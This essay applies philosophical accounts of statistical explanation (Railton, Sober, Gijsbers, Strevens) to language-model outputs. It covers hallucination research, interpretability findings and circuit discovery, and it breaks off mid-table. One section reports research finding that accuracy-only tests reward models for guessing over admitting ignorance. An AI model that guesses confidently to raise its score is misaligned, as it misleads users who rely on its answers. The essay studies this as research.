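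The probabilities explain why the program printed "Sydney" (0.15) rather than "Melbourne" (0.05), but not why it printed "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" (0.80), which was more probable. Adding the draw of 0.87 explains both, because given the weights and the draw, "Sydney" has a probability of 1 and the other two cities have a probability of 0.

Sober shows that this pattern is general. A true deterministic theory explains every contrast between the actual outcome and the alternatives the theory covers, whereas a probabilistic theory explains only the contrasts with less probable alternatives. The program's probabilities would have explained both contrasts if it had printed "Canberra" and neither if it had printed "Melbourne". Sober also suggests measuring how well a theory explains a contrast by the difference between the probabilities it gives the two outcomes. For "Sydney" and "Melbourne",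 this difference is 0.10 if the draw is left out and 1 if it is included.

Gijsbers would reject the explanation that scores only 0.10, and he would not accept one that scored 0.99 either. Hitchcock describes an observer who is surprised when a photon passes through a polarising filter. The observer thought the filter was turned so that no light could get through, but it was turned so that the photon was very likely to pass. Hitchcock thinks that telling the observer this explains why the photon passed rather than being absorbed. Gijsbers thinks it explains only why the photon could pass. The observer was wrong about what was possible, and correcting that mistake may be why the answer seems satisfying. But if the photon had had only a 1% chance of passing, the answer would have corrected the same mistake and been much less satisfying. This suggests that Sober is right to compare the probabilities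 of the two outcomes.

### Changing the source of the random numbers

Suppose the company replaces the program's random-number generator with a device that gets each $u$ from nuclear decay. Railton's verdict changes, even though the weights and scores stay the same, "Sydney" still comes up in 15% of runs, and users notice no difference.

With the new device, his model applies to the printing of "Sydney". Any decoder that receives scores of $\ln 16$, $\ln 3$ and 0, and draws $u$ from such a device, has a 0.15 chance of printing the second word on the list. This decoder received those scores, and its second word was "Sydney". It therefore had a 0.15 chance of printing "Sydney", and it did.

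With the old generator, the same law would be false. The seed had already determined the word, so the physical chance of "Sydney" was 1 on this run and 0 on most others. Railton writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." He thinks that statistical explanations are impossible for "pseudo-random" processes, which look random only because of hidden workings or uncontrolled starting conditions.

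Even with a physical device, whether "Sydney" has a physical chance of 0.15 depends on timing. If the device stores a batch of numbers in the morning for use in the afternoon, the stored numbers already determine the afternoon's answers. "Sydney" had that chance only in the morning, before the device produced the relevant number.

This may seem to count against Railton, because a user who learns that the program gives this wrong answer 15% of the time learns the same thing about the network whichever device the company uses. Sober's verdicts, unlike Railton's, don't depend on the device, because he assumes that objective probabilities between 0 and 1 can exist even in a deterministic system.

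However, Railton wants to say how this particular word came about, and the source of $u$ is part of that. Two runs that are exactly alike before the draw can print different words if $u$ comes from the decay device, but not if it comes from the generator. An account of what produced the word should reflect this difference, so the change of verdict is not a fault in his model of chance events. The change does show that the model leaves out much of what people do with probabilities. Railton grants that probabilities are useful for describing deterministic processes, but he denies that any explanation can rest on probabilities used this way.

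The decay device also shows that an outcome can depend on chance without needing a probabilistic explanation. Several words are possible before the draw, but a draw of 0.87, together with the weights and the decoder's rule, entails "Sydney", just as it did with the old generator. Railton's model lets us combine the two steps by deducing that $u$ had a 0.15 chance of falling between 0.80 and 0.95, noting that it did, and then deducing the word. Gijsbers could accept the last deduction too, and would deny only that anyone can explain the draw. The uranium nucleus has no such intermediate step, because the chance event is the decay itself. An engineer who has logged the draw can therefore explain the word equally well with either device, but can explain why the draw was 0.87 only with the old generator.

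## Whether a deterministic system can be explained by statistics

Most language models get their random numbers from a formula, which makes them deterministic. The more important question for them is whether probabilities can explain anything that a deterministic system does. Railton says they can't, because he thinks chance can explain only what happens by chance.

Gambling devices, classical thermodynamics, actuarial tables and weather forecasts all involve probabilities, and many people believe that these probabilities come only from starting conditions that nobody knows or controls. Railton accepts that, on this view, the probabilities explain nothing if those people are right, although he admits that these are among the things people most readily explain with probabilities.

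The older models of statistical explanation have also been read as excluding deterministic systems. Hempel required a statistical explanation to cite a statistical law, and he held that such laws apply only where the connection between events is itself probabilistic. Railton concludes that Hempel's model covers only indeterministic processes, and reports that Hempel came to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon's model, which uses homogeneous classes, also requires indeterminism.

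Railton's view has its most serious consequences in thermodynamics. Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, imagines a physicist in a deterministic world who puts one ice cube after another into lukewarm water. The laws allow some arrangements of the molecules from which the ice would grow while the surrounding water boiled, yet every cube melts. Physicists usually explain this by saying that the other outcome is possible but extremely unlikely, but on Railton's view that explains nothing if the laws are deterministic.

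### A deduction with an unknown factor

Gijsbers tries to keep such everyday explanations by replacing the probability with an unspecified factor, as he did for the children's eye colour. In the case of Jones's paresis, let $F$ stand for having untreated syphilis, $G$ for having paresis, and $H$ for whatever further property determined that he would get it:

$$\begin{array}{l} \text{Jones is } F \\ \text{For some } H\text{, Jones is } H\text{, and whatever is both } F \text{ and } H \text{ is } G \\ \hline \text{Jones is } G \end{array}$$

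Gijsbers calls this the non-specific deductive model. If $H$ turned out to be smoking, then Jones got paresis because he had syphilis and smoked. Gijsbers thinks the number of other syphilis patients who smoke would be irrelevant to our understanding of Jones's case.

For "Sydney", $H$ is that the draw $u$ fell between 0.80 and 0.95. The comparison with smoking is inexact because the share of patients who smoke is a fact about other people, whereas 0.15 is also the length of Sydney's stretch on this run. If Sydney's probability had been 0.05 and Melbourne's 0.15, Sydney's stretch would have ended at 0.85, and the same draw of 0.87 would have produced "Melbourne". So 0.15 helps explain the word as a length, not as a frequency.

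A vague $H$ explains very little. Gijsbers admits that we could answer any question about a determined event by saying that something determined it, and that this answer would give no understanding. He thinks understanding improves as $H$ becomes more specific. For example, "$u$ was 0.87" is much more specific than "Something about this run led to 'Sydney'", which is nearly as uninformative as saying that something determined the output.

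The model does worse with frequencies. Suppose someone runs the program with 1,000 different seeds and it prints "Sydney" 157 times. $H$ would have to be a property of the whole list of seeds. A user who hasn't seen the list could say only that it was the sort of list that leads to about 150 such wrong answers, which is nearly the empty answer again. Yet the frequency seems easier to explain than any one of the 157 answers. The main defence of statistical explanation in deterministic systems starts from frequencies like this one.

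### A spinning wheel

The defence relies on the method of arbitrary functions, which the mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf helped to develop. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains it with a wheel of fortune that has equal numbers of equal-sized red and black sections. When the wheel stops, a fixed pointer shows a colour. If the starting speed alone determines that colour, red and black alternate in narrow bands along the scale of speeds, because a slightly faster spin carries the wheel one section further. Within any range of speeds that covers several bands, about half lead to red. Strevens calls a process with this property microconstant, and the constant proportion its strike ratio.

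Nobody knows exactly how often people spin the wheel at each speed, but this hardly matters. Suppose the speeds run from 0 to 10 in some unit, and faster spins are more common, with a probability density of $f(v) = v/50$. Divide the scale into $n$ red bands and $n$ black bands of equal width, starting with red. Adding up the probability of all the red bands gives

$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4n}.$$

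With a single band of each colour, the probability of red is 0.25, because slow spins lead to red and fast spins are more common. With five bands of each it is 0.45, and with fifty it is 0.495. Other smooth densities also give a probability close to one half if the bands are narrow enough, which is why the functions can be "arbitrary".

The distribution of starting speeds cannot be completely arbitrary. Strevens mentions a trickster who controls the spins so finely that 75% of them land on red, because the speeds bunch together inside the red bands instead of being spread smoothly. Hopf observed that the bands become narrower at higher speeds, and that in the limit any density would work. Strevens replies that this has little bearing on a real wheel, because people never spin one faster than a certain speed. The method therefore needs a premise about the starting speeds. If that premise is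 about their probabilities, the same puzzle arises for the hand that spins the wheel.

There are several proposals for what the premise should be. The philosopher Rosenthal identifies the probability of an outcome with the proportion of possible starting states that lead to it, as long as that proportion is about the same in every region of those states that is not too small. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, starts from the degrees of belief that a reasonable person could have before seeing any evidence. Strevens requires the speeds of actual spins to be smoothly spread in nearly all long series of spins. He also requires that the speeds would have been smoothly spread in nearly all the series that people could have carried out but did not.

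The robustness requirement excludes accidents. Strevens imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red and half white, and by a fluke 90% are red. Another 500 draws would probably have produced about half red balls. In another universe, a country has 200 presidents before it collapses, and 20 of them are called James. Further elections would not have been especially likely to keep the share of Jameses at 10%. But another 500 spins of the wheel would very probably have landed on red about half the time. On this account, only the wheel's frequency reflects how the process that produced it works.

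### Whether leaving things out improves an explanation

Explaining the wheel's frequency in this way does not involve following any single spin. In his 2008 book *Depth*, which Gijsbers examines at length, Strevens argues that such an explanation can be better than one that follows every spin, even for someone who knows every detail.

Suppose the wheel lands on red between 200 and 300 times in 500 spins, which has a probability of more than 99.999%. One way to explain this is to list the starting speeds, describe how the wheel slows down, and calculate where each spin ended. A shorter explanation is that the wheel is microconstant with a strike ratio of one half, and that the speeds of such spins are very probably spread smoothly. The first explanation entails the result, while the second only makes it overwhelmingly probable.

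Strevens prefers the shorter explanation because he thinks an explanation should leave out whatever made no difference. When a ball breaks a window, Mars exerts a slight pull on the ball, but the window would have broken wherever Mars was. The ball's exact speed doesn't belong in the explanation either, only the fact that it was fast enough. Similarly, the exact amount of friction on the wheel makes no difference to the approximate frequency, provided the friction is the same all the way round. Strevens accepts a small loss of certainty in return for a much more general explanation.

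Gijsbers also describes an explanation that seems to have both advantages. It deduces the approximate frequency from the strike ratio and the premise that the 500 actual speeds were smoothly spread. If this worked, the long list of speeds would only add unnecessary detail to the same deduction. Gijsbers argues that it cannot work, because however evenly 500 speeds are spread, every one of them could still fall in a red band. We can exclude this only by saying how many fell in red bands, which is almost the same as stating the result. He compares this to explaining why Europe has more red cars than black ones by saying that every European country does. He is right, so an explanation that leaves out the individual speeds can show only that the approximate frequency was highly probable.

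Gijsbers also denies that leaving out details improves the explanation. One of Strevens's examples concerns finches on Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. Their average beak size increased after a drought in 1976, because the only food left was large, tough nuts, which birds with large beaks could crack more easily. Strevens thinks that describing what happened to each bird would make this explanation worse. Gijsbers replies that biologists prefer the short version because they want to understand evolution in general. Someone who wanted to understand what happened on the island that year might learn more if told, for example, that four large-beaked finches narrowly escaped predators and that the average would have fallen if they had not.

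Gijsbers also argues that it would be strange to understand an exact fact very well but understand badly a vaguer fact that follows from it. Suppose 503 of 1,000 spins land on red. Even Strevens accepts that the list of speeds explains this exact number, and if there were 503, there were also between 450 and 550. Strevens replied to Gijsbers privately that the two facts can have different explanations, because many details that matter to the number 503 do not matter to "about half". Gijsbers answers that one could add a note to the list on how many speeds would have had to differ, and in what way, for the result to be far from half.

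### Objective probabilities in a deterministic world

Strevens's argument requires a deterministic world to contain probabilities that do not depend on what anyone knows. Popper thought this was impossible. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) quotes him as saying that a subjective interpretation of probability is the only reasonable one for a determinist, and it finds the same view in physics textbooks.

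Emery's *Chance and Determinism* sets out an argument for the opposite view, that probabilities in a deterministic system can be objective. Physicists use probabilities to explain why gases spread out and are almost never seen to contract. Our knowledge and beliefs can't explain how a gas behaves, so these probabilities must be objective. Emery warns that a similar argument from prediction would be weaker, because reasonable degrees of belief are enough for prediction.

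The weak point is the claim that the probabilities explain anything. As Emery notes, the philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Roman Frigg have suggested explaining a gas's behaviour by its exact starting state and the laws. Whether there are objective probabilities under determinism therefore depends partly on the dispute between Strevens and Gijsbers. (Frigg nevertheless defends such probabilities in later work. Frigg and Hoefer (2015), in *The best Humean system for statistical mechanics*, argue that objective chances are compatible with deterministic laws.)

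People who think these probabilities are objective disagree about what they are. The philosopher Barry Loewer takes them to be a probability distribution over the ways in which the universe could have begun. Luke Glynn wants a theory of chance to fit the way scientists use the word, including scientists who do not study fundamental physics. In *Deterministic probability*, Lyon (2010) thinks the probabilities in statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are of a third kind, distinct from both chances and degrees of belief. He calls this kind counterfactual probability, and it carries information about what would have happened in other circumstances.

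Emery proposes defining a chance as a probability that explains a frequency. The same event can then have different chances relative to different facts. An ice cube's chance of melting is 0 or 1 relative to the exact state of its molecules, but very slightly less than 1 relative to its temperature and volume. Similarly, "Sydney" could have a chance of 0.15 relative to the scores and 1 relative to the scores and the seed.

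An opponent will say that only the chance relative to all the past facts is real. Emery asks why the microscopic past should have this special role. If the future is as real as the past, as relativity suggests, she thinks any reason for holding every past fact fixed is also a reason for holding every future fact fixed. Even a quantum event would then have a chance of 0 or 1. One could reply that the past causes the outcome and the future does not. But on some theories of causation, the temperature of the water causes an ice cube to melt, and the exact position of each molecule does not. This answer is less convincing for a single run of the decoder, because a different draw can produce a different word. Emery's own test, however, is whether the 0.15 explains a frequency.

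### A thousand seeds

In the run of 1,000 seeds that produced "Sydney" 157 times, the seed plays the same role as the wheel's starting speed. A very simple generator illustrates this. It multiplies the seed by 0.618034 and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so seeds 1, 2 and 3 give draws of 0.618, 0.236 and 0.854. Among the first 20 seeds, only 3, 8 and 16 give draws between 0.80 and 0.95, which is 15%, and any long series of consecutive seeds gives nearly the same share. The seeds that lead to "Sydney" are scattered among the others, like the red bands along the scale of speeds.

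This generator is too regular for real use, since any 1,000 consecutive seeds would give a count within a few of 150. Strevens points out that a probability does not by itself predict how much a count will vary, because that also depends on whether the outcomes are independent. Real generators scramble their seeds much more thoroughly to imitate independence. With independent draws, the expected count is 150 and the standard deviation is

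$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 11.3.$$

About 69% of batches would then give between 139 and 161 answers of "Sydney", so 157 is quite ordinary.

Strevens's account would explain this by three facts. Sydney's stretch takes up 0.15 of the line, the generator spreads its seeds evenly along the line, and whoever chose the seeds did so without regard to the words they would produce. The last fact corresponds to the smooth spread of speeds. The explanation fails without that last fact, because an engineer who tested seeds in advance could pick 1,000 that all lead to "Sydney", just as the trickster could pick speeds that lead to red.

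The alternative is to list all 1,000 seeds and compute the word that each one produces. Unlike the three facts, the list entails that the count was exactly 157. But it seems to explain less well why the count was close to 150. If someone replaced every seed with a new one, nothing on the old list would apply, yet the count would very probably be close to 150 again, which nobody could learn from the list alone.

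The note that Gijsbers suggests adding to the list helps only a little. It could record that the count would have exceeded 180 if at least 24 more runs had printed "Sydney". We would then know how far this batch was from an unusual result, but not why such results are rare. To know that, we need the share of all possible seeds that lead to "Sydney".

Gijsbers is right that someone with the list can deduce that the count was between 120 and 180, and that the list includes everything that determined this batch's result. But people who ask about such a count usually want to know why it keeps coming out near 150, and the three facts give a better and shorter explanation of that. Gijsbers could accept this, since he thinks scientists are right to use probabilities to explain a general pattern.

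Railton could accept much of it too. About 15% of the program's seeds lead to "Sydney", and it follows by counting that nearly all batches of 1,000 seeds produce "Sydney" between 120 and 180 times. Both are mathematical facts, and neither requires anything to happen by chance. He would object only to the step from nearly all batches to this one, because the seeds in this batch already determined its count. But if that step explains nothing, then physicists have not explained why the ice cubes melted either. That consequence is hard to accept, which is a reason to think Railton is too strict about frequencies.

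We still need the list when the count is unusual. If 210 runs had printed "Sydney", the probability of a count at least that high would have been less than one in a million. The 15% would not explain such a count, but the discrepancy would be a good reason to look for a fault, such as a program that kept reusing a few seeds. If there were no fault, we could explain the count only by going through the seeds.

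The defence also does not cover a single answer of "Sydney". The count would have stayed near 150 with almost any other seeds, but a different seed would probably have changed this answer, since 85% of seeds lead to another city. Strevens's view supports this conclusion. In one of his examples, a man leaving a party goes back to thank his host, drives off five minutes later as a result, and hits a unicyclist. If such an accident was unlikely, Strevens thinks the delay helps to explain it. If the man was drunk, the weather was terrible and the town was full of unicyclists, an accident was likely whenever he left, and Strevens would leave the delay out of the explanation.

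Gijsbers would mention the delay in both cases, because without it there would have been no accident. But Gijsbers and Strevens agree about the unlikely accident, and "Sydney", with a probability of 0.15, is more like that accident than the likely one. On both views, the draw of 0.87 therefore belongs in the explanation of "Sydney". They might disagree about a run that printed "Canberra", if its probability of 0.80 is high enough for Strevens to leave out the draw.

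## False statements by language models, explained by statistics and by mechanism

The program that prints "Sydney" is invented, but real language models also make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

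Kalai and his co-authors used facts about the training text to derive a minimum rate of false statements by language models. Researchers at Anthropic instead traced individual answers to activity inside one model.

### A minimum rate of errors

The statistical account begins with base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A base model may repeat falsehoods from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make false statements even if everything in that text were true.

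The proof compares making statements with sorting them. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random false ones. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones. We can sort the mixture with the base model by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of statements in $\mathcal{E}$. The journal *Nature* published a later version of the work, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state the result as

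$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model makes a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture that this method sorts wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the source of the training text does.

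The sorting can accept a false statement or reject a valid one. Each false statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the mixture, but the model produces each accepted one with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, over twice as much. The sorting rejects a valid statement when the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as a group the same total probability as the source does. The valid ones are few and the model gives each at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they account for little of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

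Training to predict text tends to make $\delta$ small, since a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. So a base model will make many errors wherever valid and false statements are hard to tell apart. Birthdays are hard in this way because they can't be inferred from people's names, while spelling follows patterns that a network can learn.

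### Facts that appear once

Another theorem covers facts without a pattern. It uses the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Suppose a text mentions one person's birthday five times, another's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

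Alan Turing showed that this share is also a good estimate of the probability that the next mention will be of somebody new. The errors in the theorem come mainly from people whose birthdays the model never saw. Those who appear once matter because they indicate how many such people there are. Let $s$ be the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples, and $K$ the number of wrong answers to the question that has fewest. The theorem then gives

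$$\text{err} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with a probability of at least 99%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is a rounded version of the theorem. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is

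$$0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18.$$

With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and therefore tells us nothing.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic but say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. They could also be lower, for instance if users ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in the training text.

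Capitals also appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong, but the theorem could not explain a mistake such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Nor does it explain invented references to books and articles. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same publications, so few should be singletons, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

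Errors about familiar facts may have another statistical cause. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. In a simple example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Eight set-ups of leading models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, often even though the same model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the errors. Hu and colleagues attribute them to frequent associations, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. The association between Australia and Sydney could cause errors in the same way. But their theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't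 change how the model weighs the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that frequency decides the answer.

### Tests that reward guessing

False statements can still be avoided in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Such a program would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but later training need not preserve calibration.

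"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false statements survive post-training because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.99 points on average. With a penalty of $L$ points for errors, guessing raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper give no credit for admitting ignorance.

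To show how such scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing errors on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, but correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the method improved the scores of all four models tested, even when the penalty was zero.

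This is good evidence that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring causes present models to guess. Testing the second claim would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has to keep producing plausible text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so rewards can't teach it when to decline. In their experiments, a separate program that checked answers against known facts prevented every false one. That shows outside checks can work, but it doesn't rule out teaching a model to decline through training. "I don't know" is also text, and they accept that a model can learn to produce it in some contexts. Experiments would have to test whether anything inside a model distinguishes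 what it can answer from what it can't.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out such experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced how the features affected one another and the answer, then tested the resulting hypothesis by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

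One example used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. The model completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to conversations in general switch these on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers "Basketball".

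When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But switching on the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make it decline the question about Jordan. Many of the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

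The same features help to explain a false answer that nobody had induced. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too, so it had apparently answered because his name was familiar.

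This is partial evidence against the claim that transformers represent nothing about what they know. Lindsey and colleagues say the features may track only whether a name is familiar, and the model uses that to predict whether it has the answer. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

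Later work suggests the default varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 402 wrongly and declined only 147, and every question it declined was about events after its training data ended. Answering seems to be this model's default, even when it lacks the fact. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, but this is evidence about Llama's behaviour and not its mechanism.

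Kazei also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that controls whether an answer begins like a refusal. Pushing the activity strongly in that direction made 97% of previously wrong answers begin like refusals, but only 30% ended up as refusals. Pushing it in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers. As in the Batkin experiment, stopping the model from refusing did not reveal a hidden correct answer.

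Kazei found no single feature that marked Qwen's false answers in general. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to particular kinds of error, such as replacing one number or name with another. Both findings could be right if false answers have several causes. Kazei's features also captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

### What each account explains

| | Statistical bound | Mechanism for names |
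|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | Why base models have at least a certain rate of errors | Why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered or declined one question |
| In place of a law | A theorem, with premises about calibration and the training text | A generalisation about how features affect one another in one model |
| Population | Questions that follow the frequencies of the training text | None, only selected prompts |
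| Contrastive question | Why do base models make more errors about birthdays than about capitals? | Why did the model name a paper for Karpathy but decline for Batson? |

The bound is close to what Hempel called a deductive-statistical explanation, which deduces one statistical fact from others. Hempel held that a theorem of probability can't serve as the law in such an explanation, so the empirical content has to come from the premises that the model is calibrated and that a certain share of the text consists of singletons. For any particular model, the result is only highly probable. The 99% probability is calculated over imaginary cases in which the same people have different birthdays, because the theorem treats every correct answer as a random draw. The probability therefore refers to a hypothetical population of the kind Fisher described.

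What counts as an error can also depend on the population. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Railton would call the generalisation about known names a local law at best, because it holds only in models with the right weights. It appears not to hold in Qwen. However, the interventions show that the features made a difference to the answer. Woodward requires explanations to show this, which statistics alone can't do.

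Neither the statistical nor the mechanistic account fully explains why DeepSeek gave the wrong date for Kalai's birthday. Suppose the birthday never appeared in DeepSeek's training text and the model had no other clues. Any date it gave would then have a 364/365 probability of being wrong, which is high enough to explain the error by Hempel's standard for statistical explanation. But this doesn't explain why the model gave a date instead of declining. Explaining that would require knowing what happened inside DeepSeek, and explaining why it gave that particular date would also require knowing the random draws used to sample its output.

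The two accounts are compatible for base models. The theorem holds however a network works internally, so no discovery about features could lower the minimum rate of false statements for a calibrated model. But a mechanism can make a model stop imitating the frequencies of its training text, as Claude's default of declining to answer does. Without that default, Claude answered "pickleball", much as we would expect from the theory.

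The two explanations come closer to competing when they are applied to finished models. Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy tests keep models guessing when they are unsure, as students do in exams, but training had taught Claude to decline by default. It answered wrongly about Karpathy because his familiar name weakened that default. Tests may still have affected how easily a familiar name can weaken it, since a developer who wants higher accuracy has a reason to prefer a model that declines less often. If so, the tests would explain why the default is so easy to weaken, and the mechanism would explain why Karpathy's name weakened it.

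The mechanism may also help explain errors that the bound does not cover. The false answer about Karpathy was an invented reference, a kind of error that the singleton rate does not explain. One example can't show that most invented references arise this way, but it is a reason to check whether the author's name is familiar to the model, as well as how often the title appears in the training data.

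### Likely and unlikely messages

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that a model's accuracy also depends on how probable the correct output is as text, even in tasks where this should not matter. A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the decoding rule is the same whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences, but only 13% when they were unlikely ones. Some of its wrong answers were well-known sayings. Others contained words about codes, probably because the instructions did.

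One test message contained "way of thanking" where most writers would put "way of thinking". Suppose the model decodes the letters imperfectly, so they favour "thanking" by only 4 to 1, but "thinking" is ten times as common in that position. Together, these give odds of 10 to 4 for "thinking". A system that has learned to predict text could therefore replace a correct but unusual word with a common one.

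The finding explains why GPT-4 decoded unlikely messages correctly less often than likely ones. In Salmon's terms, the probability of the message is a relevant factor that divides the class of decoding tasks. Because the researchers chose the messages, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation in existing data would be, though unlikely messages may also contain rarer words that are harder to decode for other reasons. The finding does not identify what inside the model produced the difference, or why GPT-4 decoded one unlikely message correctly and another incorrectly.

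The effect was still present in OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. o1 also tended to use more words on improbable messages. *CipherBank* (2025) found that o1 and other models often made mistakes with names in some harder ciphers. Context seldom reveals a name, so this fits the pattern, but counting types of error does not isolate the effect of probability. The effect may be smaller in the much stronger models that have appeared since.

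## Explanations of networks as estimates from a sample

Lindsey and colleagues traced one answer to one prompt at a time. More often, researchers want to know how a network handles a whole class of prompts, such as questions about capitals. They can't try them all, so they study a sample and generalise. Their explanation is an estimate, even if the network computes a fixed function and the decoder always takes the most probable word.

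### How researchers find a circuit

A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the network should complete with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way of finding the circuit behind such an ability. This method treats the network as a set of larger parts, with connections along which one part passes numbers to another.

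1. The researcher writes many prompts of the same kind and pairs each with an altered prompt that should get a different answer, for example one in which Mary gives the apple.
2. The network runs on the original prompt, then runs again with one connection carrying the numbers it carried for the altered prompt. The researcher records how much this changes the score of "Mary" relative to "John".
3. The researcher averages this effect over all the prompts, and does the same for every other connection.
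4. The connections with the largest average effects form the circuit.
5. As a check, the researcher sets every connection outside the circuit to its value for the altered prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

Let $Y(x, m)$ be the difference in score when the network runs on prompt $x$ and connection $e$ carries the numbers $m$, and let $M_e(x)$ be what the connection normally carries. With $x'$ for the altered prompt, the effect in step 2 and the average in step 3 are

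$$S(e,x,x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e,x,x')].$$

Step 5 gives the circuit's faithfulness. This is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 if it does no better than a network in which every connection has its altered value.

Step 2 requires a separate run for every connection and every prompt, which takes too long for large networks. Most researchers therefore use a faster approximation based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

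### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the result depends on the sample and the method. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. The tasks were the Mary and John task, making a verb agree with its noun, and supplying a later year than the one in the prompt.

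The effects were calculated exactly only for GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The whole search was then repeated with different prompts. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical circuits have an overlap of 1. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

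| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
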